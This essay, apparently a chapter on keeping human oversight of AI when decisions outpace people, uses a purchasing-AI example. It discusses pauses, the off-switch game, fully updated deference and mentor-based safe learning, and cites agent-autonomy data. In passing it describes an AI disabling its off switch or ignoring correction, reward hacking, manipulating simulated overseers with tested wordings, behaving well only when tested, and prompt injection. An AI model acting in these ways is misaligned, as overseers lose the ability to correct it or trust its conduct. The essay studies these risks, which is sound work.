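The simplest response is to slow the AI until people can keep up. In the purchasing case, this means limiting it to 0.22 units a day, which gives up whatever a faster AI would have earned. Tallinn and Ngo expect that once AI makes better strategic decisions than people do, systems that don't have to consult anyone will have a speed advantage over closely supervised ones. They already see a limited version of this in high-frequency trading.

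AI companies began to test this reply in 2026, though mostly on the development of new models, not on how fast existing ones act. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that he had a gas pedal but no brake. In an interview covered by 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, he asked how anyone could control "fleets of scientists" much larger and faster than any before.

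By September, Amodei thought the industry had to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He hadn't favoured a slowdown in 2023 because he thought researchers could learn little about dangerous agents from the weaker models of that time, so extra time wouldn't have helped much. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models that month to work on safety, and later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, as Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports.

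On 30 November, Anthropic said it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safety work wasn't far enough along. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports these details and adds that METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, had just found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. The waiting period gives people time to assess a model before it can add to r in the formula.

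Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is too short to matter. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he writes that Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop the car. He optimistically supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, once AI can fully improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Under Amodei's proposed law, the six waits would total between 360 and 540 days, a much more serious delay but still a short one if societies need years to decide what they want.

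Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so customers kept getting improved versions of the current generation while the delay slowed the next one.

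*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A slowdown may do little harm to the companies that use AI. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most of them are far from making full use of the models they have. It cites research that found generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. So a slowdown mainly hurts whichever developer slows first.

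That makes rivals the main obstacle to a slowdown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one, because competitors such as Elon Musk would never join. A joint slowdown could also count as illegal collusion, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A law would avoid that problem, and Amodei (2026) proposes one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But he rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that America's lead over China is large enough to make this worry manageable. He also asks Amodei whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The answer would show whether Amodei opposes a pause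 only because he fears rivals or also because he believes AI developers can proceed safely.

### Helping people assess faster

If people can't slow the AI, they might use AI tools to assess its decisions faster. The tools could summarise the purchasing AI's decisions, check its figures and flag orders the directors may want to dispute. If this let the directors meet daily and answer within half a day, the worst error at ten times the original speed would be 1 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.5, which the company can accept. At twenty times the original speed it would be 3, so the tools would have to keep improving as the AI got faster.

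Scientific peer review gives some idea of how much such tools help now. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to the human ones and surveyed the participants. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't. But 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

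*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a more detailed comparison, in which 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers picked out 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same specific criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. Extra AI reviewers may therefore add less independent checking than you would expect from their number, and the others are more likely to miss a fault that one of them misses.

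The same technology also gives people more to assess. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, says one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle. He expects AI to eventually both write and review the papers.

People cannot train an automated reviewer once and leave it, either. Tallinn and Ngo describe experiments with reward models in which people stopped supplying new judgements, and the AI eventually found bad behaviour that still scored well. They also discuss having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which they consider promising but still speculative. This method depends on the debaters exposing each other's deceptive arguments and on the judge recognising when they have.

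Giving people tools to help them judge slows an AI down less than making it wait, but the purchasing AI still can't act on a doubtful order until a director has read the summary. A competitor that lets the tool decide saves that half-day. If the company does the same, the tool replaces people's judgement with a prediction of it, instead of helping them judge faster.

### Whether moral progress can keep up

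Better tools may help with facts much more than with values. The board could use them to estimate how many jobs the valve maker will lose, but they might do little to help it decide how much those jobs matter. Wei Dai, Christiano and Shah argued about a larger version of this problem in forum threads on corrigibility, asking whether AI would speed up technology more than the moral and philosophical thinking people need to use it well.

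Christiano suspected a general pattern behind it. Compared with humans, AI might be especially good at tasks where it can quickly find out whether an attempt worked, and moral philosophy offers little feedback of that kind. He still ranked the problem well below making AI corrigible. He worried more that AI would give people destructive technologies without making them better at coordinating, and that it would help them build further AI that existing safety methods didn't cover.

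Christiano expected a corrigible AI to be as careful about irreversible commitments as a thoughtful person would be. But he said that when events force people to make a hasty moral judgement, they risk getting it wrong with or without an AI's help. Dai doubted that this caution would work well if everything else was moving very fast. He asked only for an AI at least as good at moral philosophy as at science, technology and persuasion, not for one that ruled out moral error.

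Since technology already moves faster than philosophy, Shah asked whether AI would make the gap grow faster than it would have grown anyway. He leaned towards no, because he thought humans are only just capable of philosophical progress, so AI might have more room to improve on them in philosophy than in technology. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

Dai replied that the obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning is risky, and that nobody had proposed a better one. People would have to accept either the risk or a wider gap. Developers might also spend more on technical ability because the market pays for it. Shah said that many technologies are also hard to automate because real-world experiments yield little data, whereas the internet has plenty of philosophical writing. Dai thought there was at least ten times as much scientific writing. More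 importantly, an experiment can show a scientist that a theory is wrong, and philosophy has nothing comparable. People can therefore push AI much harder in science before they need to worry that it has gone wrong.

Shah accepted that this held where AI worked on such problems directly, but his main reason for optimism was that he expected advanced AI to develop somewhat as humans had, and so to have a similar mix of abilities. His examples were systems of the time, such as AlphaStar and GPT-2. Dai agreed that this might happen but thought it risky to rely on, because nobody understands how humans came to be capable of philosophy. He asked how people would know that an AI that seemed to be helping with philosophy wasn't leading them astray. Shah called this a strong argument.

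Dai seems to have the stronger argument. The recent gains that Amodei lists are in code, biology, physics and mathematics, where people can often check the answers. These gains fit Christiano's suspicion about rapid feedback, though they don't show that AI is poor at moral philosophy. It also isn't clear what result would reassure Dai.

### Judging policies instead of single acts

People could also judge the rules that govern decisions instead of each decision. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this as a way to use scarce attention. A supervisor can't review every decision a fleet of agents makes, so they set criteria for when an agent should continue and when it should stop and ask. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly recommends limited permissions and automated checks that keep important activity within bounds people can assess.

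The purchasing board might let the AI move orders freely among approved suppliers, as long as no supplier loses more than 5% of its sales in a month because of it. Larger changes would wait for a board meeting. If 160 of the week's 168 rounds stay within the rule, the directors have to review only eight, and they can manage 20. If the rule also limits the worst possible drift to 0.2 units a day, the error can't exceed 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 units in the nine days before they answer. This holds however fast the AI works, because the rule limits how much it can change.

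Writing the rule then becomes the difficult part. Twenty manufacturers could each stay within their limits while taking away 5% of the same valve maker's sales in one month, which would put it out of business. The directors also have to notice when a rule that worked last year no longer does, which might take eight months in the case of valves. If they can't understand the AI's larger decisions, they may not understand what a complicated rule permits either.

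This reply probably slows the AI least, since it can work at full speed inside its limits. But the AI must pass up good deals that break the rule, or lose them while it waits for the board, and each lost deal gives people a reason to loosen the limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine the main selling point of such agents, their ability to work on their own. A competitor with looser limits could take the deals that the board was still discussing.

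## When asking is worth the delay

Every deal the board loses while it deliberates has a price, and so does every mistake the purchasing AI makes because it didn't ask. The AI could compare the two before each decision. Let p be the probability that it would choose correctly on its own, L the loss if it chooses wrongly, and c the cost of waiting for an answer. Acting at once costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c, provided that the person always answers correctly. The AI should therefore act without asking only if

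(1 − p)L < c.

If a bad order would cost the company $100 and waiting for a director costs $1, the AI should act without asking only if p is above 0.99. If rivals start buying faster, good offers disappear sooner, and the same wait might cost $10. The AI should then act whenever p is above 0.90, even though it predicts the directors' decisions no better than before and a bad order still costs $100.

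This holds only if the faster market doesn't change p or L, and it might. An AI that is 95% sure should ask in the slow market, where acting without asking would cost $5 on average to save $1, and act in the fast one, where it would cost the same $5 to save $10. But if the market's changes have made the AI's knowledge of suppliers out of date, so that it is only 85% likely to be right, acting would cost $15 on average and it should ask in the fast market too. Speed can also raise L by making mistakes harder to repair. If L rises to $1,000 when c rises to $10, the threshold goes back to 0.99.

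The rule also assumes that directors always answer correctly. If a director answers correctly with probability q, asking costs c + (1 − q)L, and the AI should act when p is above q − c/L. In the slow market, if the director is right 95% of the time, the threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.94.

None of this helps if the AI is overconfident. If it puts p at 0.995 when the truth is 0.95, it will lose $5 on average to save $1, and the calculation will look sound every time. Designers may do better to reduce c, for example by letting the AI reserve the valves for a day or work on other orders while it waits for a director.

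### The off-switch game

The rule assumes that the AI will accept the answer, even if the answer is to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an AI has a reason to accept that answer.

In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know how much a certain action is worth to her, and she can't write down her preferences correctly. The robot moves first. It can bypass her and act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

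Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell her and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting because it lets the human prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 20, which is the (1 − p)L term in the ask-or-act rule. The game has no penalty for delay, but if it had one, the robot should still wait if the penalty were less than 6.

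Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general case. If U is the action's value to the person and she always decides correctly, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }.

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching off (7 in the example), and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting (6). The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Even a robot that is 99% sure of the +10 does slightly better by waiting, with an average of 9.9 instead of 9.7.

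The result depends above all on the person judging well. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing by waiting and would do better to choose for itself. The more confident the robot is, the better her judgment has to be. The robot in the example should wait even if she makes the wrong choice up to 46% of the time, but the one that is 99% sure should wait only if she errs less than about 2% of the time.

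Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler wouldn't recognise a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also study a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive becomes

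Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow her interests. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game without assuming a bell curve or this pattern of mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

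Designers who make a robot as unsure as possible gain safety but lose usefulness. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the AI has nothing left to learn

The robot waits because the person knows something it doesn't. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that this reason can disappear, which it called the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the robot can find out in some other way whether the action is worth +10 or −20, perhaps by questioning her first. If the answer is +10, acting and waiting both yield 10, so it gains nothing by deferring. If there is even a 1% chance that she will press the switch by mistake,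 waiting yields only 9.9 on average, and the robot does better to disable the switch.

In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They conceded in their conclusion that with other sources, the robot might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

This would do no harm if the robot always reached the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, and point out that it still doesn't know which colour they like. It asks them, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about human preferences, but only about which colour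 people liked.

Suppose the designers of a purchasing AI let it consider only the different ways its company's directors might weigh price against punctuality. After years of board meetings, it knows exactly how they weigh the two. Then they order it to drop a cheap, punctual supplier that uses forced labour. No weighting of price and punctuality can explain the order, so the AI attributes it to human error.

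Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, thought the objection misunderstood the proposal, and said so in an exchange with Yudkowsky that the post reproduces. He argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. If they had excluded the exact goal people have but included one 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. He also said that continuing to observe is an action, and the AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it does so. Unless it is sure that people will allow this, it has a reason to ask about that too.

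Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it isn't certain. It can see that point coming and protect itself in advance. He also believed that any learning rule people now know how to state would settle on something far from human values. People would never need to stop an AI that had a perfect rule. But the rule wouldn't make the AI let people correct it, so if it had even one error, that error could be permanent.

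Astral Codex Ten didn't take a side, but said the main question was whether the AI could form a wrong picture of human values that no evidence would correct. Russell's 99.9% offers little reassurance about this, because it measures how much value people would lose, and designers can't calculate that without already knowing what people value. A reward function that leaves out one consideration in a thousand may lose far more than a thousandth of the value, as the forced-labour case suggests.

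Shah's argument that people's aims keep changing suggests another reply, since an AI in such a world would always have more to learn. This gives it a lasting reason to listen to people but not to let them stop it, since it could read the board's minutes every week and still ignore the off switch. One of Christiano's repairs for the delivery robot would give the AI a more durable reason to accept correction. The AI learns that its users want to be able to correct it, which they can go on wanting after it has learned everything else about them. But a faulty learning rule might miss this preference too.

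### Decisions that nobody can undo

Waiting is worth most before an irreversible decision. Suppose that dropping the old valve maker gains the company 10 if the new valves are good (a 70% chance) and loses it 20 if they crack (30%). A laboratory test would show whether the new valves are good, but waiting for it costs 1.

If the old supplier will close as soon as it loses the contract, switching now is worth 1 on average, while waiting for the test is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If the old supplier will stay open and the company can catch the fault early and switch back for a total cost of 2, switching now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, which is better than waiting. The odds and the test are the same in both cases, but L in the ask-or-act rule falls from 20 to 2. With c = 1, the AI must be more than 95% sure to switch without waiting in the first case, and more than 50% sure in the second.

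Option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. A developer who waits can still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building. A comparison of average costs and benefits that ignores this will favour building too soon.

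Waiting has this value only if useful information arrives in the meantime. If nobody tests the valves and the directors know no more on Monday than the AI does today, the company gains nothing from the delay. Waiting can also close off options. If a competitor will buy the new supplier's whole output by Friday, waiting loses the company that supplier, just as acting now would lose it the other one. This is likely to happen more often as the surroundings change faster, and when it does, waiting is not necessarily the cautious choice.

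### Proofs about agents that ask for help

Irreversible decisions are a particular problem for an AI that learns by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent that has to choose between two untried actions. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. Nothing tells the agent which is which, so no method can guarantee a good result. The paper therefore gives the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows it what they would do.

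*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an earlier paper by three members of the same group, studies how much help an agent needs to stay safe. In its model, the agent's score in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, which means any irreparable harm. Its overall chance is the product of these scores, so small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rounds without a catastrophe.

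Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in an ever smaller share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small sections, so that the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess in them, and it guesses wrong a fixed share of the time.

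The agent can do much better under two further assumptions. The mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known family that is simple enough for ordinary learning methods to handle. And an answer about one situation must be nearly as good in similar situations. If s and s′ are two situations, π(s) is what the mentor would do in s, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then for some constant K (the papers call it L)

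|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ K × distance(s, s′).

For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be roughly safe for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

The agent records situations in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar. In each new situation, it picks a default action and finds the closest recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the two situations are close enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its default choices. As the planned number of rounds grows, its total added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks both fall towards zero.

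The 2025 paper extends this from staying safe to doing well. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent's average reward approaches its mentor's, even though the agent begins with no knowledge, can't start again after a mistake and may never see the same situation twice. They believe this is the first proof of its kind.

The number of questions is the weak point. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows in proportion to

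T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

Ignoring constant factors, an agent could ask up to about 32,000 questions in a million steps if one number describes its situation, but about 534,000, or more than one every two steps, if ten numbers do. With ten numbers, it would have to run about four million times as long to halve that rate. A purchasing AI that tracks price, quality, delivery, stocks and a few facts about each supplier easily reaches ten. Plaut and colleagues say that giving the agent some data at the start could reduce the questions considerably.

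The paper also says that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, and it has to observe its whole situation and measure perfectly how unfamiliar that situation is, which remains a major open problem. Two other assumptions matter more for a fast-changing world. The proof assumes that the mentor answers before anything else happens, so waiting does no harm. It also assumes that the mentor's policy never changes, so it doesn't cover a board that changes its mind after the agent has almost stopped asking.

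*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious because it plans for bad cases. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, say 95%, then picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best.

Suppose the purchasing AI gives 60% probability to a model in which the new valves last, 30% to one in which they wear a little early, 8% to one in which they crack, and 2% to something stranger. With a 95% threshold, it has to include the model in which the valves crack and judge the switch by it, but with an 85% threshold it could ignore that model.

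Pessimism alone would stop the agent from trying anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate of how well it would do itself by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero.

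Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened. For any such event in a very broad class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will very probably never cause the event before the mentor does. The designers don't need to be able to define the event, which helps with disasters nobody has thought of.

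The proof requires the true model of the world to be among those the agent considers, and in general no computer could carry out the calculations. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the benefits. Even if they do, the guarantee has a drawback, because it applies to good events as much as bad ones. Few useful actions are unprecedented in a stable factory, but many are when rivals, prices and technology are all changing, and the agent would have to leave a lot of those to its slower mentor.

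### How often agents ask now

Current agents lack such guarantees, but there is some data on when they ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

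This roughly fits the ask-or-act rule if harder tasks make the agent less likely to be right. But under the rule, the agent should also ask more when a mistake would do more harm, and the study has little evidence about that. Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of the time to get approval before taking an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

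Users became less willing to be asked as they gained experience with Claude Code, which by default needs approval for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. People can find mistakes in code fairly easily by running it, but purchases may be harder to check, so people might not supervise a purchasing agent as well this way.

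Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, wrote in August 2026 that he preferred Anthropic's "auto mode", which replaces constant approval requests. He noted that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases, but he worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. This is a problem for any rule that depends on the agent's own confidence. A forged message from the board could make the purchasing AI more confident in a bad order, and so less likely to ask about it.

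Asking only before irreversible actions would take up much less of people's time. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, Claude classified the actions, and it judged each one separately. The purchasing AI could put a valve maker out of business through dozens of small order changes, each reversible within the hour.

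## Predicting what people would decide

If the purchasing AI could predict the board's answers accurately, it could act on them within the hour, and nobody would have to weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from a mistake. Bridgers discussed this possibility with a commenter she called Charlie, in the replies to her forum post with Jain and colleagues.

### The committee argument

The exchange began with Jain and colleagues' claim that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people prefer. Charlie thought this didn't hold for hard questions, because people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answer when someone asks them about it.

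Bridgers replied that the claim was narrower than it sounded. Hurried or badly informed people can misjudge their own values, but something is a human value only if humans hold it. If no human would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action isn't in line with human values. She accepted that "accuracy" was a misleading word for this.

She also suggested a better way of asking, in which carefully chosen and trained people would deliberate over a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into a draft constitution (a set of rules for its own conduct), with examples of how it would apply the rules. People would then criticise the draft, and the AI could object if their criticisms contradicted what they had said earlier.

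Charlie doubted that better asking could be the main plan. People's conclusions shift with what they happen to have read and with how someone frames the arguments, and some people may think snap judgements are an important part of being human. Charlie wanted AI to learn an account of human values that holds up despite this inconsistency, and argued that a committee might then be unnecessary:

1. A committee that reviews an AI's proposal is a physical system.
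2. An AI that is good at predicting physical systems can predict how the committee would respond to a given proposal at a given time.
3. The AI can treat the predicted response as feedback before it makes an important decision.
4. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet.

Few people in this debate would deny that people are physical systems, but that doesn't establish that their decisions can be predicted in practice. The weather is a physical system too, and nobody can forecast a particular storm a year ahead. A board's vote may depend on who speaks first or on which director slept badly. Suppose that repeating the same meeting with small variations like these would produce the usual result nine times in ten. A predictor that doesn't know about the variations can't be right more than 90% of the time, however well it understands the directors.

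The second step is harder than it looks because people also use meetings to find things out. A director might phone the valve maker halfway through and learn that it is about to lose its largest customer. To predict the vote, the AI would have to predict what the director would learn from that call, or contact the valve maker itself beforehand.

The last step follows if the AI needs only the directors' answer. But the directors may need the meeting for other reasons, such as keeping up their knowledge of the business. Without that knowledge, they couldn't tell whether last month's predictions were any good. A separate objection is that people may want to make some decisions themselves.

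Charlie added that human control is more exposed to manipulation when it depends on real people than when it is part of the AI's own decision-making, which is only partly right. An AI that acts on a predicted vote gains nothing by flattering the real directors. But if it also writes the proposal, it could test ten thousand wordings on its model of the board and use the one that wins approval. Real directors would grow suspicious after repeated attempts, but the predicted directors wouldn't remember them. Designers could prevent some of this by setting the wording before the AI makes any prediction.

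Charlie also concluded that if an AI can predict how people will behave in new situations, designers can't rely on its ignorance of people to keep it corrigible. The robot in the off-switch game had the same weakness, because it deferred only while the person had information it lacked.

### Who checks the predictor

Bridgers mainly replied by asking how anyone would know that the AI's predictions were accurate. She thought people would have to evaluate what it had learned, though not necessarily by rating its responses one at a time. She agreed that people could give less input if the AI passed, but she expected them to keep doing some monitoring, because values change and the system might drift away from them.

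She also worried that an AI able to predict human preferences perfectly might learn to deceive people or sabotage their checks on it. If it could tell when people were testing it, it might behave well in training and differently once deployed. She was reluctant to assume that the AI knows best and ignore people who disagree with it, although she accepted that this might be appropriate for safety in some settings.

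These replies don't show that people must meet before each decision. Bridgers said she was thinking more about training, evaluation and monitoring than about decisions during use. Charlie's conclusion holds if the prediction is accurate, and Bridgers's point is that only people can establish whether it is accurate. Both could be right, and then the board would check a sample of the predictions instead of every order.

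The sample has to be fairly large. A predictor that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of agreeing with the directors in all 300 of 300 random checks (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the board would need about 300 checks with no disagreements to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the board can assess 20 of the AI's rounds a week and uses three of them to check predictions, this will take 100 weeks. By then, the earliest checks will be almost two years old, and the directors may have changed their minds about many things.

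The board can make it harder for the AI to behave well only when tested. It could have the AI record all its predictions before the sample is drawn at random, so the AI wouldn't know which ones the directors would check. This wouldn't catch an AI that predicted honestly for years while it waited for one decision where deception would give it an advantage.

### Judgements that would take people very long

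Checking is harder still if the AI is supposed to reproduce a judgement that nobody has time to make. Participants in another forum discussion considered an AI that reaches, within seconds, the decision a trusted person would reach after thinking for as long as they liked, perhaps for billions of years. If this worked, people would no longer have to choose between deciding carefully and deciding in time.

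The researcher who raised the idea saw no way to tell whether the AI was reproducing the long judgement faithfully. Developers can train and test it on questions people answer quickly, then hope it also succeeds on the slow ones. He imagined two copies of himself deciding the same question, one with AI helpers and one without. If they disagreed, he would be more inclined to trust the unaided copy, because the helpers might have influenced the other in an undesirable way. But people want the helpers for questions that are too hard to answer alone.

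Another participant doubted that all thinking can be shortened. Suppose the brain contains a hidden process that scrambles each thought and changes itself each time. The thousandth round of reflection then depends on the 999 before it, and an AI that has seen only a person's quick answers can't calculate the result. Philosophical reflection might work like this. If it does, an AI could pass any number of tests and still fail on a question that requires long reflection, because passing would show only that the tests didn't include one.

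The researcher answered that a person with AI helpers can always ignore them, so the person should do at least as well as they would alone in the same time. This gives some reassurance about quality, but the quick answer may still differ from the one the person would have reached after long reflection.

### When the answer depends on how people are asked

Even if an AI could predict people's decisions perfectly, there may be no single decision to predict. Suppose the AI knows that the directors will keep the old valve maker if they hear about its machinists before they see the prices, and drop it if they see the prices first. These predictions alone don't determine whether the AI should keep the valve maker.

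Shah dealt with such cases in his exchange with Armstrong. They were discussing an AI whose actions would determine which of two new AI designs people deployed, when either design would take the world into uncharted territory. He thought the AI should do what a well-motivated personal assistant would do, namely explain both possibilities truthfully and ask. If it could already predict every response, and the final answer depended on the order of the questions, he suggested this procedure:

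1. Ask people how they want the AI to put questions to them, or how they would like it to help them reflect.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, choose at random among the options or take an average.
3. If there is no time to ask, act on the best guess about what they would prefer.

Asking the directors how they want the facts presented can help a great deal. They may say that they always want to see prices first, or that they want all the facts on one page. Asking them also prevents the AI from choosing the order that produces the answer it prefers. But their reply may depend on how the AI phrases the question, and if the AI asks them how to phrase it, that reply may depend on phrasing too.

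Random choice and averaging can also give different results. An AI with five facts to present can order them in 120 ways. Say the directors would keep the valve maker after hearing 84 of these orderings and drop it after the other 36. The valve maker then has a 70% chance of keeping the contract if the AI picks an ordering at random, but is certain to keep it if the AI follows the decision that most orderings produce. Splitting the contract in proportion is another way to average, but it might leave both suppliers with too little work to survive.

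Shah thought cases like these were unlikely to come up, could go to a human, or didn't matter much. Tossing a coin is reasonable if the directors have no strong view, but much less reasonable if they have strong views that conflict, or if the choice is irreversible and the machinists will bear the consequences.

Rapid change causes the most trouble for Shah's rule for emergencies, because he assumed that an AI would seldom have to act before it could get people's opinions. If the surroundings change faster than people can assess them, the AI might have to do so every day, and its best guess would become the usual way of deciding. The quality of those guesses would then matter more than anything else in the procedure.

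### Rare errors in many decisions

Under the ask-or-act rule, an AI that predicts the board correctly 99% of the time is accurate enough to make a single decision without asking if waiting would do more than a hundredth of the harm of a mistake. But over 1,000 decisions, it will be wrong about ten times, and the purchasing AI makes that many rounds of changes in six weeks. If its errors are independent, its chance of making none in 1,000 decisions is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). These prediction errors come on top of any mistakes the directors would have made themselves.

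Errors often share a cause, and those that do tend to occur in the same kind of decision. Ten mistaken orders for paper clips would hardly matter. But if the AI has never learned that the directors object to forced labour, its ten errors might be the ten occasions when a cheap supplier used forced labour. The AI could then be 99% accurate overall and still be wrong every time on the question the directors care about most.

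A high score may also reflect how predictable the board is. If the directors approve 95% of proposals, a program that always predicts approval will be right 95% of the time but miss every rejection.

### Choosing the best-looking proposal

Matters get worse if the AI uses its predictions to search for a proposal that the board will like. Suppose it considers 100 proposals that are all equally good, and the directors would give each of them 60 points out of 100. The AI's predictions are right on average, but each one has a random error:

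predicted approval = true approval + error.

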